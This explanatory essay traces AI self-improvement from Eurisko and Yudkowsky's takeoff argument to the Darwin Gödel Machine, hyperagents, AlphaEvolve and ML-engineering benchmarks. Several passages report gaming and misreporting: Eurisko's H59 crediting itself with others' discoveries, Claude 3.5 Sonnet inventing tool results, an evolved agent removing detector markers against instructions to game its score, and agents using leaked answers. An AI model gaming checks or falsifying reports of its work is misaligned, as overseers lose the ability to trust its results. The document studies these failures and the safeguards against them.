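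The second win is better evidence of feedback than the first. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules only a week or so before the 1982 tournament, which would not have given Eurisko enough time to find a winning fleet in 1981. But its general heuristics from 1981 still worked, including one that favoured designs near, but not at, an extreme. The earlier discoveries made later ones faster, though only in designing Traveller fleets.

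### Changing its own code

Lenat stored the program's control loop as a set of units so that Eurisko could rewrite it. Its attempts always introduced bugs, which Lenat blamed partly on Eurisko's poor grasp of programming.

Smaller changes sometimes worked. Lisp, the language Lenat wrote Eurisko in, has a fast test called EQ, which checks whether two references lead to the same object in memory. A slower test, EQUAL, checks whether two objects have the same contents. Eurisko worked out from examples that EQ was a special case of EQUAL, and it began replacing EQUAL with EQ in its own code to save time. Most of these replacements introduced bugs, but a few improved the program. Eurisko also discovered that running EQ first made EQUAL faster, which exposed a fault in the Lisp system.

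Eurisko had very little skill at rewriting source code, which was central to Yudkowsky's threshold. It could make a local substitution without knowing what the surrounding code was for, but it failed at the larger changes that might have made it better at discovery.

Its scoring system had a different weakness. One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, just short of the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see why it scored so well. They eventually found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat found the problem hard to fix because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. In the end he set aside a small section of code that the rest of the program could not modify. Modern self-modifying programs have also gained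 scores they did not earn.

Another heuristic classed all machine-made heuristics as terrible and marked them for elimination. It was machine-made itself, and Eurisko happened to eliminate it early.

H59 counts against an early takeoff, because a program that raises its score without improving gets no better at finding improvements, and people had to notice the fault and repair it. But it supports Yudkowsky's concern about goals, because a very simple rule, with no understanding of what it was doing, defeated the measure the program's makers used to judge success.

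### Why the gains ran out

Lenat traced the trouble to how both programs represented their knowledge. AM defined each mathematical concept with a short piece of Lisp and looked for new concepts by making small changes to the code. For instance, its definition of a set of sets checked that an object was a set and that everything in it was a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gave a list of lists, also a sensible concept. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so a small change to a short definition often produced another mathematical idea. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same kind of change mostly produced nonsense, and Lenat concluded that AM's success had been partly luck.

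Lisp had no such natural fit with heuristics. At first each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of code, one for its conditions and one for its actions, some longer than a page. Small changes to these blocks almost always produced useless rules. Over several years Lenat's team split the blocks among many specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to three. Small changes then began to produce good heuristics again. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown therefore give representation a "crucial and unique role" in forming theories.

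This explains why a program like Eurisko tends to stall. As its discoveries become more complicated, its usual changes no longer suit the language that describes them, and it needs a better language. Eurisko could extend its language a little, defining on average one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. But people had led the redesign that enabled it to find heuristics.

The results suggest that k, the average number of further improvements each improvement leads to, was well below 1. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting. Only eighteen of these improved its machinery for discovery: eleven useful heuristics and seven new kinds of slot. None of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. In one run the program gave Traveller its own agenda, gradually ran out of things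 to try, and days later merged what was left back into the agenda for games. If each discovery had led to at least one more of equal value, the work would not have dwindled. Lenat's team helped throughout, so k for the program alone must have been lower than its overall progress suggests.

Lenat was more hopeful. In 1983 he reported growing success and planned to focus on designing three-dimensional microchips, where Eurisko had already found a compact device that performed two logical operations at once. He thought the program did best in fields that people had barely explored, and he knew that his general conclusions came from the same experiments they were meant to explain. Ken Haase, who was building a successor to Eurisko at MIT, was less impressed with the line of work as a whole. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), he observed that AM had seemed to bring superintelligent machines close,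 but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed.

Other researchers complained that they could not tell what had made the programs work. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich considered AM a success as a demonstration but a failure of method, because nobody had carried out the follow-up studies needed to explain its results. His complaint also applies to any estimate of k, because Lenat's papers record many discoveries but don't separate the program's contribution from his own closely enough to measure how far the program could have gone alone.

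### The comparison with igniting the atmosphere

By 2001 Eurisko was years in the past, and Yudkowsky admitted that it seemed absurd to speak of it taking off. He still held that Lenat had taken a real, if tiny, risk by switching it on, because no system of its kind had existed before and nobody had shown that it could not improve itself without limit. Yudkowsky wrote that "the sole safeguard was the impossibility of a hard takeoff", since nothing in Eurisko's design would have influenced what happened after one.

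Yudkowsky compared this with the Manhattan Project, where some scientists had considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He repeated a claim that they put the probability at three in a million before the first test. A later paper by the physicists Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, dated 1946, used calculations to show that a self-sustaining reaction in the air was impossible. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had ever considered Eurisko a risk, and he found the contrast disturbing.

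Yudkowsky was right that someone should have asked the question, but his comparison with a nuclear reaction spreading through air is much weaker as a guide to the size of the risk. Such a reaction can spread only if the burning gas produces energy faster than it loses it. Physicists could estimate both rates from known laws and compare them. Yudkowsky suggests that "an essentially similar set of calculations" might apply to Eurisko, but he does not supply them. Eurisko's failure to take off cannot replace those calculations, because a few runs of one program do not show what a revised version or a faster computer could do.

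The limited hardware of the early 1980s could not prove that Eurisko was safe, because nobody knew how small a program capable of open-ended self-improvement could be. In *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame quotes the specification of AM's original computer, which had 256,000 words of main memory, or roughly a megabyte. Lisp took up 140,000 of those words. Eurisko later ran on newer machines, but they were still tiny by modern standards.

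Lenat's results allow a rough limit on the chance that Eurisko would find a major improvement by luck. In microchip design, about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. Suppose that a major redesign of Eurisko needed three changes at once, each with a one-in-500 chance of being right and useless without the others. Finding it by trial would take about 125 million attempts. At one attempt a minute, about as long as Lenat expected a single heuristic to run, that would take almost 240 years. The true odds for self-redesign could be very different, and these figures became available only after the program had been running for some time. The calculation also does not cover a series of small changes that are each useful alone and make the next one easier to find. Lenat would have needed an estimate of k to bound the chance of that kind of takeoff.

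He could have reduced the danger without such an estimate by running the program briefly, checking how fast it was improving, and only then running it for longer, as Fermi had done when testing his reactor. Lenat's morning reviews served a similar purpose, but a takeoff lasting a few hours could have begun and ended overnight. Yudkowsky proposed giving a program like Eurisko an automatic counter of improvements, which would react sooner. H59 suggests that the counter would have to be in code the program could not alter.

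These precautions would not have given a runaway Eurisko good goals because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, superhuman thought might arise in a part of the program that was never meant to think.

### The recovered source code

Lenat kept his later code private, but in November 2023 the programmer White_Flame found copies of it in a public archive of files from Stanford's artificial-intelligence laboratory. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes how White_Flame searched for file names printed in Lenat's thesis, where Lenat had invited readers to "steal AM". The search led to Lenat's old directory, which contained AM, Eurisko and what appeared to be his Traveller work. Enthusiasts got Eurisko code running again in 2024. The archive may not include the later versions that Lenat developed on Xerox machines.

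A working copy of Eurisko could help answer the question that Lenat's papers leave open. Each unit has a slot for its creator, either the person who typed it in or the heuristic that produced it, and another for when it was created. Researchers could let the program run without anyone pruning its heuristics, then count how many useful new heuristics each useful heuristic had produced. The average would directly estimate k. They would have to judge usefulness independently of the program's scores and check the creator slots for entries added by rules like H59.

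## What self-modifying AI programs achieve today

Eurisko made progress only while Lenat and his team pruned its heuristics and redesigned the language it stored them in. Since 2023, researchers have built programs that rewrite their own code for days without anyone choosing the changes, and some have more than doubled their scores on programming tests. These programs work by trial and error, as Eurisko did, whereas the most rigorous earlier design for a self-modifying program relied on mathematical proof.

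### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The program starts with one part that acts on the outside world, for example by controlling a robot, and another that searches for proofs. Its programmer supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the starting code and what people know about the environment. The axioms include a utility function, a formula for how well the program is doing.

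The proof searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove, for each, that making it now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. Once it has a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher itself.

If the machine leaves its code unchanged, it can keep searching and may find a better rewrite. The proof must therefore show that making the current rewrite is better than continuing to search, which keeps the machine from accepting a small gain that blocks a larger one. The machine can change its utility function, but only if the change is an improvement by the old function's standard. Yudkowsky wanted this kind of stability for Friendliness, although the proof protects only the goals that the programmer managed to write down.

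The requirement for proof also makes the design impractical. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so the machine will never be able to justify some useful rewrites. Limited time is a more serious problem. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-generating programs and gives exponentially less to longer ones. If the programming language has ten instructions, a program of twenty instructions gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time. Even if that program needed only twenty steps to produce its proof, a computer running a billion steps a second would take more than 60,000 years to find it. The machine could replace the searcher with a faster one only after proving that the replacement was worthwhile.

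Some improvements are easy to prove. Schmidhuber's example is doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher, which will almost certainly save more time than the short time the change takes. Most changes to a modern AI system are harder to prove beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, point out that a new testing tool might help or hinder an AI coding agent, depending on how its language model was trained and what it is working on. Developers have no axioms from which to derive the answer, so they try the tool and observe the results.

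### Replacing the proof with a test

The systems that followed Schmidhuber's design use a language model to propose changes and a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, to evaluate them. A language model by itself only produces text. To act as an agent, it needs a scaffold, the code around it that includes prompts, tools and control flow. An agent that can program can edit its own scaffold, since it is ordinary code.

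An early example was the Self-Taught Optimizer, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023. It used a language model to improve programs, including its own code. It solved small algorithmic puzzles, such as finding values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, and could not work on arbitrary software projects.

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes an agent that could improve its own code. In each round, the program tested its latest version on several benchmarks. The best version so far then examined the records of all the earlier ones, chose an improvement and wrote it into the code. The benchmark score counted for half of a version's ranking, and low cost and speed counted for a quarter each.

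One of the benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects that people had checked to make sure they could be solved. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the agent's success rate on 50 of these problems rose from 17% to 51%, with a peak of 53% in round 14. Along the way, it fell from 47% in round 9 to 27% in round 13. With so few problems, chance alone can easily move a score by seven points, but a drop of twenty suggests that some changes made the agent worse.

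The largest gains came where the first version had poor tools. At first, the agent could change a file only by rewriting the whole file, but it soon built itself tools for editing part of one. Its scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, rose only from 65% to 71%.

In a second experiment, Robeyns and colleagues tried the method on competition mathematics and difficult science questions, and found little improvement. The agent averaged 76% across the two sets. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model the agent could call, scored 87% and 79% on its own. The researchers suspected that the extra steps in the scaffold, the code around the model, interrupted its reasoning. Rewriting that code may add little when the model already does a task well.

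### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The agent just described always builds on its best version. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of earlier versions and can return to any of them. It starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The program chooses a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores are more likely to be chosen, as are agents with few working offspring.
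2. A language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and describes it in the form of a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes the change to a copy of its own code. The modified copy is the child.
4. The program tests the child on ten programming tasks. A child that can still edit code gets another 50, and the strongest candidates on SWE-bench get 140 more.
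5. The child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit software. Its score can be lower than its parent's.

Other things equal, the formula for choosing parents gives more weight to agents with fewer working children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12. The program is therefore slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent.

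A change that does no good at first can make a later improvement possible. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a program that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. The run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the success rate rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the run. On the full benchmark, mostly tasks the program had not used, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

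Zhang and colleagues ran weaker versions of the system to find out which parts mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

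In the version where the original agent makes every change, the agents still improve, but their improvements do not help make the next change. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. About 60% of the full system's gain was therefore possible without better agents making better modifications. The other 40% is evidence that better agents do make better modifications, though this share may be an overestimate for SWE-bench because the full system cost more than twice as much to run.

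The archive made a larger difference than self-modification. Without the archive, one bad change gave all later changes a worse starting point, and the program made almost no progress.

The best agents had acquired better tools and procedures. One change let an agent replace a particular passage in a file, whereas the original agent had to overwrite the whole file. Many later improvements built on this change. Other changes made the agent try a task several times and use a language model to pick the best attempt. Human developers had already found similar improvements. On SWE-bench, the best of these agents performed about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, but worse than the leading commercial systems.

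Claude 3.5 Sonnet was below human level in general intelligence, so the system improving its own code here was too. Nobody chose its modifications during the run, which gave it more autonomy than Eurisko had. But people had written the selection procedure and the tests, and the program could not change either.

### Scaffold and weights

The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 iterations without changing the weights of its language model. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and most of a model's abilities lie in them. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a future version could rewrite its training script and produce a new model, but they left this out because training is expensive and complicated.

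Most other self-modifying agents have the same restriction. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor from late 2025, rewrites its control logic, its tools and how it analyses errors, as The Decoder reported in *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision*. Live-SWE-agent, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its tools while working on a task. Commercial products modify themselves less. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reviewed products documented up to September 2026 and found that many keep memories or learned skills between sessions, while fewer change the code that runs the agent. None publicly offered to update a model's weights from the customer's code.

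Some AI programs change their own weights. For example, AI systems have learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by playing against themselves, with each improved version providing a stronger opponent for the next. But as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Hyperagents*, the learning algorithm in those systems stayed as people had designed it.

An agent can edit its scaffold with little computing power and test the new version at once, but the model inside still limits which problems the agent can understand and which changes it can think of. Changing the model's weights could raise that limit, but training a large model takes far more time and computing power than editing a few Python files. Yudkowsky expected weak feedback from an AI that could rewrite only a few of its components, and a scaffold is a small part of a modern agent.

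A better scaffold can still make a large difference. When Zhang and colleagues ran the original SWE-bench agent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, it solved 19% of the tasks, no more than it had with the older model. The evolved agent solved 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The original scaffold was too poor to reveal the difference between the models.

### Whether the gains transfer

An agent that has merely adapted to one model or one benchmark should lose its advantage when either changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on this are mixed:

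| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

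The agent evolved on SWE-bench also outperformed the original when it ran on other models and on Polyglot, where it did almost as well as the agent evolved there. The Polyglot agent, which had been tested with o3-mini as it evolved, was barely better than the original when it ran on either Claude model. Zhang and colleagues interpret both sets of results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but the Polyglot agent's results give little support for that. Its scaffold may have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models did not share.

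The Huxley-Gödel Machine evolved an agent on SWE-bench Verified using GPT-5-mini. Its developers then tested whether the agent transferred to a larger model, GPT-5, and a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite. According to *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), the agent matched the best officially checked results of human-designed agents. The paper calls this human-level performance, meaning that the scaffold was as good as a human-designed one, not that the agent programmed as well as a person.

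Scores on coding benchmarks have continued to rise. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a system by Liu and colleagues that solved 78.3% of a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The Liu system also solved 93.3% of Polyglot. The two systems used different language models, so the figures do not show how much of the rise came from better self-modification.

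### Whether the program gets better at modifying itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself, because modifying an agent is a programming task.

Some of its results support this. About 51% of the agents it produced could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every change. Better agents were less likely to produce agents that couldn't. But an agent that can still edit code is not necessarily better than the one that made it, so these figures measure only part of the skill.

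*Huxley-Gödel Machine* more directly tested the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption that an agent better at programming is also better at modifying itself. It found that an agent's own benchmark score was an unreliable guide to how well its descendants would do. This weakens the assumption, since an agent can get better at the tasks without getting better at producing successors. The program therefore rates an agent by the results of its whole line of descendants. This method found better agents than earlier methods had, with much less computing time.

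*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) identifies a possible reason. Earlier systems based each change on one agent's attempt at one task, usually a failed attempt, which gives little evidence of what is wrong with the agent. The Mendel Gödel Machine compares results across several tasks and lines of descent before it makes a change, similar to how Gregor Mendel worked out which traits pea plants inherit.

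*Hyperagents*, a paper by a team that included two of the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers, reports the most direct measurement of the skill. In the earlier system, people wrote the step that turns a failure into a proposed improvement, and the program could not change it. A hyperagent combines the part that does the task and the part that makes modifications into one program, which can rewrite both parts.

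Zhang and colleagues first let hyperagents improve themselves at predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and at designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then moved the hyperagents to a third job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the part that makes modifications and let it produce new graders for 50 iterations. They measured skill by how far the best grader's accuracy rose above the first grader's.

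| Source of the part that makes modifications | Median gain after 50 iterations |
|---|---|
| Original, untrained hyperagent | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to the first two jobs | 0 |
| Hyperagent trained on the first two jobs | 0.63 |

The hyperagents had learned something general about making improvements. When the researchers transferred only the part that makes modifications, the gain was 0.62, so almost none of the benefit came from what the agents had learned about the jobs. The hyperagents had written code to record each version's score and kept notes on what had worked. According to one note, a change had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of submissions, and the next version corrected this.

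The size of the gain is misleading, though. The initial graders scored zero because they did not give their answers in the required format, so part of the 0.63 came from learning the format. A zero in the other rows may likewise mean that an agent never got the format right.

The experienced hyperagents started faster, but a further experiment suggests that their advantage did not last. Zhang and colleagues let them continue for 200 iterations, now with the freedom to rewrite themselves completely, and they reached a score of 0.64. Hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.61 in the same number of iterations, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

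In the earlier test, the experienced hyperagents had also reached 0.63 after only 50 iterations, with the part that makes modifications frozen. Another 150 iterations with the freedom to improve that part added almost nothing. If k had been above 1 for this kind of improvement, that freedom should have produced more than it did, even though a score can level off because the remaining tasks are harder and a human-designed grader scored only 0.67 on the same test. The researchers say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

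After 80 iterations, the Darwin Gödel Machine still had the highest score of all the versions, and its developers did not know whether a longer run would have improved it further.

Models are also still worse than people at designing agents for other tasks. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) had models build and refine agents in five fields, and these agents rarely matched human-designed ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had the best results. On one benchmark, it took 46% less time and 23% fewer turns than Opus 4.6. This improvement came from Anthropic training a new model, not from an agent changing its own scaffold.

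### AlphaEvolve and the training of its own model

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, links self-improvement to model weights indirectly. A person gives it a description of a problem, a simple program that solves the problem badly and a way of scoring solutions. It then uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to the program, tests the results and builds on the ones that score well. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and code for multiplying matrices among AlphaEvolve's uses.

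AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and has helped to speed up their training. Training a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices, and AlphaEvolve made one piece of the code that does this for Gemini 23% faster. Google DeepMind reported that this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve's developers described the gains as moderate and said that they took months to feed back into AlphaEvolve, because a better Gemini has to finish training before AlphaEvolve can use it.

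By those figures, the improved code had taken up only about 5% of the training time. Even if AlphaEvolve had made that code infinitely fast, training time would have fallen by only about 5%. To keep the loop going, the system would have to find savings elsewhere. If each new generation of models led to another 1% cut, halving the training time would take 69 generations.

Faster training also doesn't by itself make a model more capable. Google could use the saving to train the next model for longer, which might make it slightly better at finding further savings. Or it could train the same model more cheaply, in which case the loop stops. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its mathematical treatment of self-improvement, where lower training costs alone don't establish that a system will keep becoming more capable.

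AlphaEvolve also relies on people for much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out how to state mathematical problems so that AlphaEvolve would produce valid solutions. They often discovered what they had left out of a problem only when they saw the results. In terms of the seed-AI argument, AlphaEvolve runs a great many trials and has some skill in choosing them, while people decide what counts as an improvement.

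Researchers working on Gemini's safety used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that detect something of interest from a model's internal activity. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), they report that AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap in error between a simple probe and the best possible one. But in a typical project, performance on other data lagged behind the score AlphaEvolve was optimising. The researchers had to find out why before they could start a larger run.

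### Higher scores without better work

That kind of lag can arise without any tampering, when a program fits the peculiarities of its test data. A self-modifying program can also raise its score by interfering with how the score is produced. This happened in Eurisko, where the heuristic H59 got credit for other heuristics' discoveries, and in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

During long tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result without running anything. For example, it might report that all the tests had passed when it had not run them. Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to evolve an agent that didn't do this. To detect the fault, they had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever the model used a tool. If the model's own text contained those markers, it was imitating a tool's output.

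Over 150 iterations, one line of agents made real progress, first improving the record of tool use and then trying ways to remove invented results. It reached a score of 1.67 out of 2. Another agent scored the full 2 after only two modifications by removing the code that added the markers the detector looked for, although its instructions said to leave the markers alone. The model could then continue inventing results without being detected.

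The researchers hid the scoring code from the agents and saw more gaming when they left it visible. Hiding it did not stop the gaming entirely, because the scoring relied on a record that the agents' own code produced. Lenat had protected Eurisko by putting some code beyond the program's reach. In the newer system, the code that needed protection included the part of the agent that reported what it had done.

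The fraud was easy to recognise once someone read the modification. It would be harder to spot in a long series of changes that each added a little to a misleading score. Zhang and colleagues found no such problem in their main experiments. They checked in particular for agents that had memorised answers, because the model that proposed improvements had access to the official tests for the tasks it was analysing.

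The problem persists with stronger models. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* took precautions against this kind of cheating but still found that pressure to raise a score could lead to misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers wanted. One response is to judge changes by a measure the program never sees. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, a 2026 system called AIDE² keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. The hyperagent experiments also hid their final test tasks from the agents. Zhang and colleagues caution that this stops agents from learning the test answers but not from gaming the scores that guide their evolution.

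## How well AI systems do machine-learning engineering

Most of today's self-modifying agents do not change the weights of their language model. Nobody knows how to make a model generally more capable by editing billions of weights directly, so developers have to train it. They collect data, write code that adjusts the weights to fit the data, run the code for hours or months on specialised processors, measure the result and try again.

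Yudkowsky made the takeoff threshold depend on skill at rewriting code because he pictured a program whose abilities lay in code it could read. To improve itself as deeply, a language model would have to do machine-learning engineering, running experiments and training a successor. Each trial is expensive, so the system's choice of trials matters a great deal. Since 2024, researchers have built several tests that compare AI agents with people at machine-learning engineering.

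### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset, such as taxi fares or images of skin lesions. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 past competitions into a test for AI agents. An agent gets the data, a description of the problem and 24 hours on a machine with one GPU, the type of processor developers use to train models. It has to train a separate model to make the predictions, and may not fill them in from its own knowledge. The test then ranks its score against those of the people on the original leaderboard, and the agent can earn a bronze, silver or gold medal.

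The standard for a medal depends on how many teams enter the competition. Bronze requires a place in the top 10% when there are a thousand or more teams, but only the top 40% when there are fewer than 250. Winning medals across many different problems is much harder than winning one, and by October 2024 only nine people had ever won medals in 75 competitions.

The best agent in the first tests won a medal in 16.9% of the competitions. It combined OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle that searches a tree of solutions. The scaffold mattered a great deal. An older model, GPT-4o, won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE but in only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds, which sometimes stopped within minutes despite instructions to use the whole day.

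By February 2026, the top agent on the leaderboard of OpenAI's *mle bench* page had won medals in 77.8% of the competitions, but its developers had acknowledged that it used test answers that had leaked into the data. In a competition to predict which requests for a free pizza succeed, for example, one column reveals the outcome. The leaderboard flags this agent and the second-place agent, which scored 62.7%, for using leaked answers. Two agents without the flag scored 61.3%, the equivalent of 46 competitions out of 75. They won medals in 80% of the easiest competitions but in only 40% to 42% of the hardest, which would take an experienced engineer more than ten hours, not counting the time to train models.

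Even 61.3% probably overstates the agents' ability, because they can use methods invented after some of the competitions took place. The human scores in three competitions are also so close together that the best is hardly better than the median. But the agents of 2024 had the same advantages, so they are unlikely to explain most of the rise.

Agents do much worse on less familiar problems. In *ReX-MLE*, Kenia and colleagues (2026) tested agents on medical-imaging challenges, using models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Claude families with AIDE and two other scaffolds that also appear on the MLE-bench leaderboard. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile, below practically all the human experts. The agents lacked medical knowledge and also made engineering mistakes. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better, but the result suggests that success on Kaggle shouldn't be treated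 as a measure of machine-learning engineering in general. Chan and colleagues had already noticed that agents did well on problems that a standard method would solve, but had trouble recovering from their own mistakes.

### How the ranking changes with time

Whether agents or people do better also depends on how long they have. RE-Bench (Wijk et al., 2024) gives agents and human experts the same seven research-engineering problems under several time limits. On most problems, the agents can check their score as they work. The agents did better than the experts under short limits but worse under longer ones.

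A second test, *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), shows this reversal in detail. It asks agents to replicate 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. An agent gets the text of a paper and some clarifications from its authors, but may not look at their code. It has to write all the code itself, which then runs on a fresh machine so that graders can tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

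For each paper, one of its authors helped write a marking scheme that divides a successful replication into smaller requirements until each can be marked pass or fail. Each pass-or-fail requirement covers whether the code is correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper's. A larger requirement's score is the weighted average of the scores of the requirements it was divided into. The 20 schemes contain 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements in all. A language model does the marking, since marking one attempt could take a person tens of hours.

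Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score in the main experiment, 21.0%, and OpenAI's o1 came second with 13.2%. Most of the models stopped early because they claimed to have finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. When the researchers changed the prompts and prevented the models from stopping early, o1's score rose to 24.4%. Claude's fell to 16.1%, probably because the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better.

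For a human baseline, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning. They worked on four of the papers, with three separate attempts at each, and could use AI assistants. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. Meanwhile o1 worked for 36 hours, and the researchers graded its progress at intervals. The comparison went like this:

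1. In the first hour, o1 quickly wrote a lot of code and took the lead. The people's scores rose slowly, perhaps because they were still working through the paper.
2. After the first hour, o1's score mostly levelled off, while the people's continued to rise.
3. After about 24 hours of work, the people overtook it.
4. On the three papers for which the human attempts lasted 48 hours, the people reached 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1.

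If the test had lasted an hour, o1 would have seemed better than the experts. The comparison favours the experts in one way, because their score is the best of three attempts and o1's is an average. But this can't explain why o1 stopped improving. It could produce a first version quickly, but then failed to work out how to improve it.

Repeated attempts can partly make up for this weakness. On MLE-bench, GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions when given 24 hours for each, and in only 11.8% when given 100 hours. With six separate 24-hour attempts at each competition, it won at least one medal in 17.0%. Starting again was therefore more useful than continuing, although someone would still have to identify the best of the six attempts. The early argument for a low threshold similarly relied on the idea that many trials that each use few resources can compensate for poor choices.

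GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024, and newer models can complete much longer tasks. They are also much better at an easier form of replication, rerunning a paper's experiments with the original code and data. On CORE-Bench, which tests this, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*.

### Post-training a language model

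*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the seed-AI idea, because one language model has to improve the weights of another. It tests post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which merely continues a piece of text, into a useful assistant. An agent gets one of four small base models, a benchmark on which to improve it, ten hours on a powerful GPU and access to the web, but no training data or starting code. The agent may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. The seven benchmarks cover mathematics, science, programming, health advice, creative writing and function calling, which means issuing correctly formed commands to other software.

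In one of these runs, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a version of Google's Gemma model on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

1. It tested the base model on 20 problems, and the model solved none of them.
2. It searched for training data on the web and wrote a training program with a filter to remove copies of the test problems.
3. It started training on 203,178 examples. After almost six hours, with 38% of the work done, the run hit a time limit and failed.
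4. It reduced the data to 20,000 examples and trained successfully. The new model wouldn't load because a file was missing, so the agent found and downloaded the file. The model then solved 28.7% of 150 problems.
5. With 48 minutes left, it ran a last round of training on 30,000 examples, which raised the score to 37.3%.

The whole run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent's model. The agent handled every technical fault by itself, but it lost more than half its time because it had not estimated how long the first run would take.

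In March 2026, the best agent in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the previous September. The untrained base models averaged 7.5%, and the versions post-trained by their own developers averaged 51.1%. Each benchmark's weight in these averages is inversely proportional to the gap between the developers' version and the base model, so a point on a hard benchmark counts for more than a point on an easy one. The gap was 27.5 points on competition mathematics and 83.5 on function calling, so a point in mathematics counted for about three times as much.

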